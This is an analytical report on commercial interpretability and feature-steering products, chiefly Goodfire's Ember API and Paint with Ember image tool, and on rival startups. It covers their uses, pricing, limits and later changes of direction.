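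Ember's documentation was written for programmers and gave less space to safety than to other uses. Goodfire's *Get Started* lists six worked examples, and only the one on jailbreaks has an obvious connection to safety. A month before the launch, in Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Eric Ho had pitched feature steering to developers almost entirely as a way to control tone, persona and brand voice.

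| Use | Method | Kind of work | Where Goodfire stressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, persona, brand voice | Raise or lower style features | Customization | Launch announcement, Ho's essay |
| Promoting Coca-Cola | Detect talk of drinks, then insert brand material | Customization | Documentation |
| Forgetting celebrities | Set fame features to negative values | Customization | Documentation |
| Longer, complete code | Detect a request for code, then switch prompts | Capability work | Documentation |
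| Financial sentiment | Feed three features to a decision tree | Capability work | Both |
| Finding sarcastic posts | Add up the sarcasm features | Capability work | Documentation |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Detect an attack, then raise refusal | Capability work with a safety purpose | Both, most strongly at launch |
| Red-teaming | Steer toward harm to find weak points | Safety assurance | Launch announcement, through Haize Labs |

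In one of Ho's examples of customization, a company with ten customer segments could keep one prompt and adjust the conciseness and technical detail for each. In another, a customer service agent offers bigger discounts when it detects anger. Ho conceded that steering can't teach a model anything new, and he presented it as an addition to prompting, which was still cheaper for most of these uses.

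The Coca-Cola example shows what conditions added. In the version Goodfire documented, the program detects that the user is asking about drinks, stops the request, fetches details of a brand deal and passes them to the model. Bissell (2025), in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, demonstrated a simpler version live by asking which drinks go well with pizza. The model began with general remarks, and when it got to soft drinks, an inserted instruction led it to call Coca-Cola a classic match for pizza. A user would have seen one continuous answer. Bissell guessed that the model would otherwise have suggested a generic cola, but he did not run it without the instruction. There is no sign that Coca-Cola or any other advertiser bought such a service. If one had, the customer would have been the advertiser or the chatbot's operator, whose interests can differ from the user's.

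Goodfire's *Removing Knowledge* offers a variant that acts as if it doesn't know about famous people. According to Contrary Research, the developer sets certain features to negative values, including one for celebrity names and one for celebrities' relationship histories. The model then describes Brad Pitt as "a human who designs and creates things". This might be useful to a company worried about gossip or libel. But the name overstates what steering does, because the weights still contain everything Llama learned about Brad Pitt. The steered model also gives a vague answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. A customer who needed proof that a model had lost some knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, would need much stronger evidence.

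The sentiment classifier is more interesting because it uses features to classify text rather than to steer the model. Goodfire ran financial news through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded how active certain features were, and trained a small decision tree on the results. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature's activation is above some threshold. The tree reached 75% accuracy with just three features, labeled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". Anyone can read the tree to see why it classified an article as positive, which is an advantage over having a language model classify the article directly.

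The accuracy is harder to judge without knowing what share of the articles were positive. Calling every article positive would score 50% if half of them were, and 70% if 70% were. Contrary Research also describes a search through combinations of features to find the best set, which can inflate the measured accuracy unless the final test uses articles that weren't part of the search. Goodfire was careful to write that such classifiers "may" be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning, and it called the testing initial.

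Goodfire made a stronger claim about jailbreaks, saying that detecting an attack and then raising the refusal feature made the model much more robust "without affecting performance, latency or cost". Goodfire's *Jailbreak Resistance* reports a drastic drop in successful attacks on prompts from StrongREJECT. Because StrongREJECT is a set of forbidden requests, it cannot measure how often the model refuses harmless ones, which was the main drawback when O'Brien and colleagues raised a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. Raising the feature only after detecting an attack should avoid much of this problem if the detector rarely mistakes ordinary requests for attacks, so a buyer would want to know that error rate first.

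Bissell's confidentiality demonstration has a similar gap. He gave a Llama model his email address and told it never to reveal it. The model agreed, then revealed the address as soon as he asked. Bissell clicked on the word "confidential" in the model's reply to see which features were active. When he raised one for sensitive information by about 60%, the model refused. This is a good way to debug a failure, but one refusal doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the address private.

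Very little of this is strictly safety assurance, though Haize Labs' red-teaming is the clearest exception. According to Contrary Research, the early partners as a group improved safety-benchmark scores, gained new scientific insights and sped up audits for personal data. The audits are associated with Rakuten. Contrary Research also reports that several unnamed leading AI developers use Ember for internal evaluations. The public service ran only Llama models, so a developer wanting to examine its own unreleased model would have needed a private arrangement with Goodfire.

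### Prices and limits

During the closed beta, Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* listed rates of $0.18 per million tokens for the 8B model and $0.88 for the 70B model, subject to change. These rates applied to input and output tokens combined. Customers who only collected features from existing text paid for input alone, which suited classification. By August 2025, according to Contrary Research, the rates had roughly doubled to $0.35 and $1.90.

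Any company could host the same Llama models, so Ember's prices are easy to compare with those of hosts that offered no steering. Novita AI's *Changelog* (2024) and a notice from Groq give prices from the month Ember launched. Cerebras' *Exploration Tier Details* (2025) dates from the same month as Contrary Research's figures. LM Market Cap's *Together AI Pricing*, a 2026 tracker, lists prices for Together AI's fast "Turbo" version. Together AI's *Announcement of pricing changes to Together's serverless API* (2024) covers the more expensive "Reference" version it sold of the older Llama 3 models.

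| Service | 8B model, per million tokens | 70B model, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ember, closed beta | $0.18 | $0.88 |
| Ember, by August 2025 | $0.35 | $1.90 |
| Novita AI, December 2024 | – | $0.39 |
| Groq, December 2024 | – | $0.59 input, $0.79 output |
| Cerebras, August 2025 | $0.10 | $0.85 input, $1.20 output |
| Together AI Turbo, 2026 | $0.18 | $0.88 |
| Together AI Reference, from September 2024 (Llama 3) | $0.40 | $1.80 |

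The beta rates match Together's Turbo rates. If Together charged the same in 2024, as seems likely, Goodfire's testers paid the ordinary price of running Llama and nothing extra for steering. The later Ember rate for the 70B model was a little over twice the Turbo price and nearly five times Novita's. Only Together's Reference version cost about as much.

Ember charged $1.90 per million tokens for the 70B Llama model, which was $1.02 more than Together Turbo and $1.51 more than Novita. This premium over ordinary hosts is the best available measure of what Goodfire charged for interpretability. The rest was the going rate for running Llama, which required Goodfire to pay for computing.

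Goodfire also limited each organization to 50,000 tokens a minute across all of Ember's functions, according to Contrary Research. With 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per request, that allows about 33 requests a minute, enough for a pilot or a modest chatbot but not for a large consumer product. Cerebras allowed 300,000 tokens a minute on its exploration tier but only 50 million a day, less than the 72 million a customer could use by running Ember at its cap all day.

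Auto Steer and AutoConditional had a separate limit of 30 requests a minute, compared with 1,000 for search. Contrary Research takes this as a sign that these advanced functions needed far more computing power, which is plausible. The limit would rarely have affected developers, though, because they need Auto Steer only when setting up a variant, not for every answer.

### How much could it earn?

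The price and the cap together set a ceiling on what one self-service customer could pay. For the 70B model:

50,000 tokens × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 30 days = 2.16 billion tokens a month

2,160 million tokens × $1.90 per million = $4,104 a month

A customer at the cap would pay $49,248 over twelve months, so Goodfire would have needed about 203 such customers to take in $10 million a year. This assumes 30-day months and list prices, with no negotiated contracts, higher limits, discounts or free credits. It also assumes that each customer runs at full capacity every night and weekend, which few customers do.

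| Customer | Monthly bill | Customers needed for $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70B model, at the cap all month | $4,104 | about 203 |
| 70B model, at the cap for 8 hours on 22 working days | $1,003 | about 831 |
| 70B model, at the cap all month, beta price | $1,901 | about 438 |
| 8B model, at the cap all month | $756 | about 1,102 |

Even the largest of these customers would have paid less in a year than Goodfire would spend on one machine learning researcher. Much of the bill was for ordinary hosting. About $2,200 to $3,300 of the $4,104 was the premium over Together Turbo or Novita prices, and that premium also had to cover the cost of building the SAEs.

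The assumption about contracts is the weakest. A large company that wanted Ember in production would almost certainly have negotiated its own limits and price, and a few such deals could have brought in more money than hundreds of self-service accounts. The ceiling applies only to the public, pay-per-token business, so Goodfire's total income may have been much higher.

Contrary Research reported in about August 2025 that the number of tokens Ember processed was "nearly tripling monthly", but it gave no starting point, and fast growth is easier from a small base. At $1.90 per million tokens, Ember would have to process about 439 billion tokens a month to bring in $10 million a year. A service that handled 1 billion tokens a month and tripled every month would get there in under six months, so if the trend had lasted, Ember would have been a serious business by early 2026. But the users Contrary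 Research describes are hackathon participants and hundreds of researchers doing basic interpretability work. One hackathon in November 2024 gave more than 200 researchers in 15 countries access to Goodfire's tools. Such users help a company's reputation and recruiting, but they don't usually run chatbots around the clock at a company's expense, and some may have been using free credits.

### Filtered features, free SAEs

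Before the launch, Goodfire removed features it considered harmful, such as those for explicit material or malicious behaviour, and filtered what users typed and what the models wrote. It removed about 30% of features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model. Both figures include dead features, which never become active, so the difference doesn't show that the smaller model had more harmful features. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, and Goodfire traced them to the real chatbot conversations on which it had trained its SAEs. Safety researchers could apply by email to study the removed features.

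The filter made sense for a public service, since users could turn up a feature for violent crime to make a model write about it. But content moderators could use the same feature to detect violent content, so removing such features made Ember less useful for some of the safety work Goodfire hoped to attract, at least for customers who didn't apply for special access.

On 10 January 2025, 18 days after the launch, Goodfire gave away the SAEs. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* says that they were the models behind Ember and presents the release as a way to speed up interpretability research. The SAE for the 8B model read layer 19 and had an average of 91 features active at once, while the one for the 70B model read layer 50 and had an average of 121. Anyone could now download them and steer Llama without paying Goodfire or going through its prompt and answer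 filters.

Goodfire had promised this release in the launch announcement, so it evidently never planned to rely on exclusive SAEs for income. It could still sell convenience, in the form of servers, Auto Steer, conditions and maintenance. That was worth more for the 70B model, whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision and need several expensive graphics processors. A hobbyist could run the 8B model on a single processor. Goodfire ends the announcement by inviting readers who want something similar for their own models to get in touch, which suggests that the free SAEs also served as samples for custom projects.

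Ember gave every customer the same SAE for a given model, and Goodfire sold it for both steering and classification. This also had a technical drawback. Goodfire found that steering works better with narrower SAEs that keep fewer features active and sit near the middle of the model, while classification probably benefits from wider ones nearer the beginning or the end.

### The end of the public API

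In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its older posts about steering: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." Software companies deprecate a product when they stop recommending or supporting it, often before shutting it down. Goodfire gave no reason in the notice. The notice covers only the demo and the API, so Goodfire may have kept using the same tools privately with partners.

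Any explanation is therefore an inference. Lack of money is an unlikely reason, since Goodfire announced its $150 million funding round in the same month and could easily have kept a small service running. More likely, Ember had little prospect of earning enough to justify the engineers' time it took up. The price ceiling and the competition from prompts and Goodfire's own free SAEs both support this explanation.

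Ageing models probably played a part. An SAE works only with the model it was trained on, and by February 2026 Llama 3.3 70B was 14 months old. To keep up, Goodfire would have had to build a new SAE for each important open model. Ho had already written in his November 2024 essay that his customers were avoiding fine-tuning so that they could move quickly to newer models. He offered steering as the answer, but a customer who had built a product on Ember's features would have had the same trouble moving.

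Goodfire's plans for Ember had also changed since the launch, when the company aimed to make interpretability accessible to the broader community. In April 2025, announcing its $50 million round, Goodfire said it would develop Ember "in partnership with customers", and by the time of the notice it was looking for a small number of design partners. Ember may have worked well as a way to find such partners. It gave Rakuten and Haize Labs a product to try and gave hundreds of researchers access to Goodfire's tools, regardless of what they paid. The old page about Llama 3.3 70B now has the deprecation notice at the top and, further down, an advertisement for Silico, the platform Goodfire sells to companies building their own models.

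## Paint with Ember and control of image models

In May 2025, while its text API was still running, Goodfire released Paint with Ember, a public web tool for steering an image model. It had a canvas and a palette of concepts. A user could brush a pyramid into one corner and a wave below it, and the model drew a picture with both in roughly those places. The case for steering over prompting is stronger for images than for text, because dragging a pyramid to the left is easier than describing in words how far it should move.

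### From patches to concepts

The tool ran on SDXL-Turbo, a 3.5-billion-parameter image model from Stability AI. Like other diffusion models, SDXL-Turbo starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. It needs only one to four steps, so the picture could change almost as fast as the user painted.

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* explains how the canvas connects to the model. The researchers worked on one early block of the network, down.2.1, where SDXL-Turbo sets the overall composition. This block represents the image as a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each with its own vector of 1,280 numbers, much as each token has a vector in a language model. At the model's usual output size of 512 by 512 pixels, a patch covers 32 by 32 pixels, which limits how finely users can paint.

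Goodfire trained an SAE with 10,240 features on these vectors, with an average of 10 features active per patch. Some features were surprisingly specific, such as those for Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo and Buzz Lightyear. Others represented actions. One was for putting one's hands on one's face in distress, and when the researchers added it to a picture of a monkey, the monkey put its paws on its face.

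Single features were too fine to paint with, because one picture has hundreds of them active and a dog alone may involve dozens. Goodfire therefore grouped them with non-negative matrix factorization. The method starts from a table X, with a row for each of the 256 patches and a column for each of the 10,240 features, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

X ≈ SB

S records how strong each concept is in each patch, and B lists the weight of each feature in each concept. Neither may contain a negative number, so one concept can't cancel out part of another, and the method tends to split a picture into parts that add up. In one of Goodfire's examples, a language model that can read images labelled the parts as a galloping horse, a grassy field and background trees. Between three and eight concepts per picture usually gave the most intuitive split. The factorization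 makes new concepts for each picture from the same set of features.

### Adding a lion

At an engineering conference shortly after the release, Bissell painted a lion's face on the canvas, made it roar and then removed its mane. The same kind of edit can be followed through the two tables with invented numbers. Suppose the canvas has three concepts, sky, grass and lion face, so that S holds 256 × 3 = 768 numbers. Painting the lion over a block of 4 by 4 patches sets 16 of them to 2. If the lion's recipe in B gives a weight of 1.0 to a lion-face feature and 0.6 to a mane feature, the activations in each painted patch are:

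lion-face feature: 2 × 1.0 = 2.0

mane feature: 2 × 0.6 = 1.2

The SAE's decoder turns these activations back into a vector for each patch. The tool injects the vectors at down.2.1, and the rest of SDXL-Turbo generates the image.

Suppose the user opens the lion concept and lowers the mane's weight from 0.6 to 0.1. This changes one number in B and leaves S as it was. The mane's activation drops from 1.2 to 0.2 in all 16 patches, so the vector for each of those patches changes by −1.0 times the mane direction. This is the same arithmetic as steering a language model, applied to one region of a picture.

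| Action | Table | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the lion | S | 16 strengths go from 0 to 2 |
| Drag it to the right | S | The 16 strengths move to other patches |
| Erase half of it | S | 8 strengths go back to 0 |
| Weaken it everywhere | S | 16 strengths go from 2 to 1, which halves both features |
| Thin out the mane | B | One weight goes from 0.6 to 0.1 |

As Bissell removed the mane, the lion began to look like a tiger, and he suggested that the model might represent a tiger as roughly a lion without its mane. But he was adjusting other parts of the recipe at the same time, so the demonstration can't show how much of the change came from removing the mane.

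### What the brush could not do

Earlier versions of the tool let users type any prompt while they painted. Results were hard to predict when the prompt described something different from what was on the canvas, and Goodfire found in user tests that people enjoyed the tool more when the prompt set only the style. The canvas couldn't control style because down.2.1 governs composition. Goodfire expected that SAEs on later layers could control style, but the public version never included them.

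Labeling the features was also difficult, as it had been in text. To label a feature, the researchers generated three images with the feature turned up and an empty prompt, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to describe what the images had in common. This works for a feature that represents hats, but not for one that represents a position, because a position has no appearance of its own. Feature 770, for example, is active only in the four corners of an image, and feature 6214 is active along the top border. The factorization that grouped features into concepts also often assigned whole concepts to these positional features, which produced stripes along the edges, so Goodfire excluded them when it computed the concepts.

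The palette of 10,240 features also had gaps. No single feature represented a cat's head. A concept that blended several features drew a cat's head well, but the strongest of those features drew a strange creature when the researchers painted with it alone. For named people, the model used generic face features at this block and added the likeness later, so a user could place a face but not easily choose whose it was.

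Goodfire illustrated this with well-chosen pictures but did not report how often an edit works. The best measurements come from the academic group whose work Goodfire built on.

### The EPFL work

In October 2024, seven months before Goodfire's release, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, published the first version of a study that trained SAEs on SDXL-Turbo. The current version, *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), covers four blocks of the network with 5,120 features each. The researchers concluded that down.2.1 determines composition, while a later block fills in colour, texture and style. Goodfire cites the study to explain its choice of block. According to EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, Goodfire also used the group's technique for making preview pictures of features.

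*One-Step is Enough* has a free online demo in which a user generates an image from a prompt and then paints single features onto it. Unlike Goodfire's tool, the demo includes brushes from the style block, such as tiger stripes and fur. According to the instructions, not all brushes suit all images, and the demo is for research only.

Goodfire's main additions were a larger SAE for the composition block and the layer of concepts above it, which let users drag a whole object or edit the features that make it up. Goodfire took the factorization from a 2018 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, who had used it to group neurons. The LessWrong post *Case study interpreting manipulating and controlling CLIP* had already grouped SAE features to control pictures from the image model Stable Cascade, with a live demo. Goodfire turned these pieces into something that a person with no training could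 enjoy within a minute, which is a real contribution but hard to protect from competitors.

Surkov and colleagues also tested how well such edits work. They generated images from two prompts that differed in one respect, such as a leopard on a rock and a bird on a rock, starting both from the same noise. They then moved features from the leopard's region into the bird's. One score measured how far the result moved toward the leopard prompt, and another measured how much the picture changed overall. A good edit scores high on the first and low on the second. They repeated this for nine kinds of edit and compared moving SAE features with moving single neurons and with moving the raw activity without an SAE.

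The methods did about equally well for most kinds of edit, though none could reliably change a subject's pose. SAE features needed far fewer parts than neurons (40 to 640 in the tests, compared with 12,800 to 204,800), but the raw activity was just as effective and requires no SAE.

This resembles the results for text, where simpler directions matched or beat SAE features. An SAE doesn't seem to produce better edits, at least by these measures. Its advantage is that it provides a ready-made set of concepts to choose from, whereas with the raw method somebody first has to generate a picture that contains the thing they want to copy. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *CASL* that the features of SAEs trained without labels don't match concepts people understand, which limits reliable control over images. They propose training with labelled concepts instead. A company that did this would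 know what each feature represented, but would have to choose the concepts in advance.

Surkov and colleagues at EPFL trained their SAEs on SDXL-Turbo running in a single step, but the features also worked in its four-step mode and in the slower, full-size SDXL model. They therefore expect the features to work on most of the 8,700 adaptations of SDXL that users had shared by October 2025. They didn't test this, but if they are right, a seller could use one SAE for a whole family of models instead of training a new one for each customer.

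### A tool without a price

Goodfire doesn't appear to have charged for Paint with Ember. It invited anyone to try the public version and released the SAE for free. Contrary Research lists token prices for the two text models but none for the image tool. Goodfire has published no usage figures, and the known users are Bissell, who used it on stage, the people in Goodfire's user tests, and curious individuals such as Strad. Strad called such interfaces one of Ember's two main commercial uses, but that describes Goodfire's hopes more accurately than its sales.

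Goodfire could legally have charged for Paint with Ember. Stability AI's *Select a license* lets businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue use SDXL-Turbo commercially for free, but requires larger ones to buy a licence. A big design company would therefore have had to pay both Stability AI and Goodfire, unless it wanted the method for its own model.

The tool ran for at least nine months but is no longer online. It was still up in February 2026, when Bissell gave out its address in an interview, but the conference's later write-up of Bissell's talk describes the demo as retired. The SAE, which dates from May 2025, is still available on Goodfire's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It is the only SAE there for an image generator.

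No image company is known to have licensed the method. Microsoft is the only partner named in Goodfire's 2026 funding announcement, *Our Series B*, that offers image tools, and nothing connects the partnership to those tools.

No other company is known to sell an image or video product from 2025 or 2026 that it markets for control through internal features, although a small product could have gone unnoticed, and a large editing program could use the technique without advertising it. The closest case is an Adobe Research project by Rohit Gandikota, Nick Kolkin and others to map the visual knowledge inside diffusion models and let everyday users control the output with it. Adobe presents the project as research. Gandikota earlier worked on concept sliders, which adjust one chosen quality of an image, such as how closely a landscape resembles a particular style of art. Contrary Research also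 credits Tilde, a rival startup, with work on improving video generation, but names no video product or customer.

The market for a feature-based brush may be weak, because artists can already control where things appear by marking part of a picture and asking an ordinary image model to redraw it. They would pay for the brush only if it were faster or more precise, and nobody has published a test of that with working artists.

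### Why Goodfire built it

In its launch post, Goodfire said it wanted Paint with Ember to show that access to a model's internals allows kinds of interaction that a black box rules out. It also considered image models convenient for research because anyone can see at a glance whether an edit has worked. It expected the lessons to carry over to other fields, where a scientist might one day "paint" a molecule in the same way. These reasons had little to do with selling to artists, though Goodfire mentioned new forms of creative expression as one possible benefit among several.

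The evidence fits this account better than the idea that Paint with Ember was a failed product. Bissell called his image work "sort of like a research demo" in Latent Space's February 2026 interview with him and Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Goodfire also published its method in detail and released the SAE, which a firm planning to sell the tool would have had good reason to keep private. As interface research, the project produced at least one usable finding, that people disliked having a prompt compete with the canvas.

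The tool was also useful as advertising. Bissell ended his conference talk by sending the audience to the demo and to Goodfire's jobs page. The demo was probably well suited to this, since viewers can understand an image of a roaring lion without the explanation that a steered sentence often needs. The number of customers or employees it brought in is unknown.

It also impressed people inside the company. Deng said in the interview that it was probably the first time the team felt the work could change the world. By then she was looking for partners who build video models, robots and world models, which simulate an environment. Goodfire later uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face whose name suggests activity recorded from a robot's wrist camera. One use Deng proposed was detecting harmful actors in simulated scenes. Labelling enough real examples by hand would be impractical, so a developer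 might steer with SAE features to generate scenes with such actors, then train a probe on those scenes to serve as a safety monitor. Deng offered this only as an idea.

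## Other startups selling control of model internals

Goodfire deprecated its public steering API about 14 months after launching it. Two other startups founded in 2024, Tilde and Reticular, also began with steering and then turned to other work. Wisent gives its software away. Guide Labs and CTGT still offer control over a model's internals in late 2026. Guide Labs offers it through its own language model, and CTGT offers it as a way for regulated companies to enforce their policies. Goodfire's Ember charged by the token for steering other companies' open models, and none of these five startups appears to do the same.

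### One rule for one company

Tilde Research's *Sieve* came out in December 2024, about a week before Ember. It is a method, with free code, for using SAEs to stop a model from doing one specific thing. It addressed a problem at Benchify, a startup that had a language model write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to expose bugs. Benchify wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text, because tests that used ordinary string functions were much less likely to raise false alarms, even if they covered less of the program.

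Benchify had asked the model not to use regexes, but that hadn't worked. The instructions were already long, and changing them to deal with regexes made the model neglect other parts. Marks adds in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, an Alignment Forum thread, that Benchify had also tried having a second model rewrite the answers.

Tilde and the researcher Adam Karvonen compared several ways of intervening inside the model. One was to push against the regex feature at every token. Another was to push only when the feature was active, which in simplified form is:

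h' = h − αd_f if a_f > t

h' = h otherwise

Here t is the threshold at which the edit switches on. The other methods took their directions from labelled examples, either by subtracting one average from another or by training a probe. The tests used a small Gemma model from Google and Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 generations for each method. According to Tilde Research's model card, *sieve coding*, the team trained new SAEs for Llama on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. The evaluation code measures regex use, has a language model grade the generated tests, and uses MMLU to check whether the steered model has lost general knowledge.

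Tilde claims that the SAE methods achieved "Pareto dominance", meaning that for any setting of a rival method, some SAE setting did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Its repository has trade-off curves for each model. The result is the company's own, but anyone can rerun the code.

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote that if the result held up, it would be the first known use of SAEs on a problem "found in the wild". *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists work by Karvonen and colleagues, apparently Sieve, as one of the specific uses where SAEs seem to be the best available method.

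Marks also had doubts. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the team had been unlucky with the probes' training data, and he guessed that the problem would disappear as larger models got better at following long instructions. The comparison also left out the simple alternative of throwing away any test that contains a regex and asking for another. Sieve's developers said they hadn't considered it and expected it to do well. At the time of that discussion, Benchify had not put Sieve into production because it was busy with other parts of its software. So the best-known case of SAE steering solving a company's problem led to no known deployment, and there is no public record of Benchify paying for it.

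### Why a narrow rule suits steering

If a generated test has 300 tokens and the regex feature is active on 12 of them, steering at every token changes 300 vectors, while conditional steering changes only 12. Conditional steering therefore leaves much less room for side effects. A pirate persona has to show throughout an answer, so the edit has to act on almost every token, including those that state facts.

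A narrow rule is also easier to tune, because a program can count how many tests contain a regex at each steering strength, whereas a person or another model has to judge whether a tone is warmer. But conditional steering depends on its detector. If the feature doesn't activate when the model is about to write a regex, the edit never happens, and if it activates on harmless code, the edit makes that code worse without any benefit.

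Steering does not work for every narrow rule. *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON*, a post on Hugging Face, argues that SAE steering fails for structured data formats such as JSON, where one misplaced bracket can make a whole file unreadable. This is probably because valid JSON requires the right symbol at every point, while Sieve only had to suppress one recognisable habit. Steering with a direction that represents "JSON" can make a model more likely to use the format without ensuring that the brackets match.

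A program that can check a rule can also enforce it by asking the model to try again. A model that breaks one rule 10% of the time needs an average of 1/0.9 = 1.11 attempts to produce an acceptable answer. With 20 such rules, each broken independently, the average is 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8.2 attempts. Cutting each failure rate to 1% would reduce that to 1.2. Steering could save a lot of computing for a customer with many rules, provided that 20 simultaneous edits didn't interfere with one another. Sieve tested only one edit. Its developers said they were looking for tasks where text matching can't detect a failure. On such tasks, it is harder both to retry failed answers and to prove to the customer that steering works.

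### Two firms that changed direction

Tilde raised $8 million in a seed round led by Khosla Ventures. Contrary Research reported that by August 2025 Tilde had shifted to infrastructure that spreads out the cost of training interpretability models, such as systems for collecting activation data. It has since worked on making AI models cheaper to train and run. One release, MoMoE, is free software for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates*, a company tracker, repeats the claim that MoMoE makes text generation up to 70% faster than with existing software and cuts memory use by up to 90%.

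*Aurora* (2026), which Tilde published in June, describes a new optimizer, the algorithm that decides how to change a model's weights at each step of training. It builds on Muon, an existing optimizer that chooses the update U by solving:

maximise Tr(GᵀU) subject to ‖U‖₂ ≤ η

G is the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each weight, and η limits the size of the step. The researchers found that Muon can leave many neurons dead, meaning they stop contributing. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is larger than n, Aurora also requires every row of the update to have the same squared length, n/m before scaling by η. Each row feeds one neuron, so every neuron gets an equal share of the update. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports that a researcher at the company Pleias found that Aurora beat Muon and another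 standard optimizer on a 600-million-parameter model.

Aurora still depended on someone looking inside a model and noticing the dead neurons, but it would give a customer a better-trained model, with no features to adjust. Tilde has therefore moved toward capability work for companies that train models, though it has published the method openly and no paying customer is publicly known. *Tilde jobs, careers, and hiring context*, a page in the recruitment directory Fast AI Jobs, now describes Tilde as an AI infrastructure company with at most ten employees.

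Reticular joined the startup accelerator Y Combinator in autumn 2024, offering to steer protein models for design partners, presumably drug or biotechnology companies. In its launch post, it argued that interpretability suits biology because experiments are slow and data are scarce. As a demonstration, it steered a model toward brighter versions of green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a marker in cells.

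The company's research paper, *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025), is more careful. The researchers trained SAEs on ESM2-3B, a model that reads a protein's amino acid sequence. Another model, ESMFold, uses ESM2-3B's internal activity to predict the protein's three-dimensional shape. By steering features in ESM2-3B, the researchers could change how much of the predicted protein's surface was exposed to the surrounding liquid without changing the sequence.

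This shows that the features influence the prediction, but it doesn't produce a new protein. A laboratory makes a protein from its sequence, and changing ESM2-3B doesn't change how that sequence folds. A customer would need a different sequence and a laboratory test showing that it has the desired property. The fluorescence demonstration was therefore closer to a product.

Reticular no longer advertises either. Y Combinator's *Reticular* page describes the company as "Scaling Genomic AI for Embryo Selection" and lists a team of two. Embryo selection uses genetic predictions to help choose among embryos during fertility treatment, so its customers would be clinics or prospective parents. Reticular has not publicly explained the change or disclosed any funding beyond the accelerator's.

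### Guardrails and company policy

Wisent finds its directions by comparing pairs of responses, one that a developer likes and one they don't. The simplest method of this kind is the subtraction of averages that AxBench tested. A developer can use the resulting direction to flag when a concept appears or to steer the model. The evidence for flagging is stronger, since AxBench found that such directions were among the best ways to detect a concept but did poorly at steering.

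Wisent has marketed control of model internals as a way to make models safer and to change their personality. Its package Wisent Guard offers monitoring and guardrails against harmful content and hallucinations. Its Product Hunt launch page, *Wisent*, carries the slogan "AI. Now with Personality" and promises models that are safe, free of hallucinations, happy or depressed. No independent test of these marketing claims appears to exist. Contrary Research estimates Wisent's funding at £250,000 to £500,000 and describes its method as quicker to set up than SAEs but less thorough.

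Wisent's launch page listed its main product as free, and its code repository describes the software as "100% free, self-hosted and open-source". Wisent may charge some customers for hosting or support. In July, the directory RankmyAI (2026) listed a Wisent API with an unknown price. It also says that Wisent works with GPT-4 and Claude, which is doubtful because the method needs access to model internals and both models are closed.

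CTGT aims at larger buyers. In its own description on Y Combinator's *CTGT* page, the company offers "the deterministic layer for frontier intelligence" to businesses in heavily regulated industries. It says that prompts and fine-tuning can't give these businesses mathematical certainty, and that its product, based on mechanistic interpretability, can. This is a strong marketing claim. A program can apply the same edit to the vector h every time, but the later layers still turn the edited vector into probabilities for the next token. Even the strongest refusal setting in the Phi-3 Mini tests let 4% of unsafe requests through, so a bank that needs certainty still has to check the model's answers.

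CTGT's pitch has moved in roughly the opposite direction from Tilde's. Its first funding announcement, carried by the National Law Review, stressed the limits of computing power. Pulse 2.0's *CTGT* put the round at $7.2 million and described a training method up to 500 times faster than existing ones, although it also mentioned enforcing company policies. By 2026, enforcing these policies had become the main offer. CTGT evidently still works on model internals, since it advertises on Built In for engineers who can edit a model's features and build control vectors (another name for steering directions) for enterprise use. According to the job site Simplify, it also launched Concordance in October 2026, a product that finds the first step at which an AI pipeline's behaviour diverges. Several established products already do similar tracing, which doesn't necessarily require access to a model's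 internals.

### A model with the controls built in

Guide Labs thinks the other firms start too late. Its paper *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that SAEs and probes search a trained model for controllable concepts that the model may never have had. Guide Labs instead trains a model to use concepts that people can name. Investors led by Initialized Capital put $9.3 million into its seed round.

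Guide Labs released the model Steerling-8B in February 2026. The company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that users can turn concepts up or down without retraining the model, and can trace any token it writes to the context, to concepts and to the training data. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and says that it performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The company's later technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), claims that interpretability and capability improved together as the company increased computing power over a thousandfold range.

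If the concepts work as described, they would avoid the labelling problem that Ember had. But a sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, points out that training a model to activate the right labels may teach it merely to look interpretable. The named concepts could activate correctly while something else determines the answer. This could happen only if the model had an unlabelled route to the output. A buyer could test this by changing each concept and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts.

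Guide Labs sells access to its model through Clarity, which *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes as an invitation-only research preview. Guide Labs publishes no price and asks interested companies to get in touch. Customers also have to use its 8-billion-parameter model, which is a much bigger commitment than adding steering to a model they already use. Clarity may be a better fit for a lender that has to explain its decisions than for a software company that wants the strongest model available.

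### The five firms compared

The table lists the customers each firm has aimed at, which may not be the customers it has.

| Firm | Control product | Intended payer | Kind of work | Known funding | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
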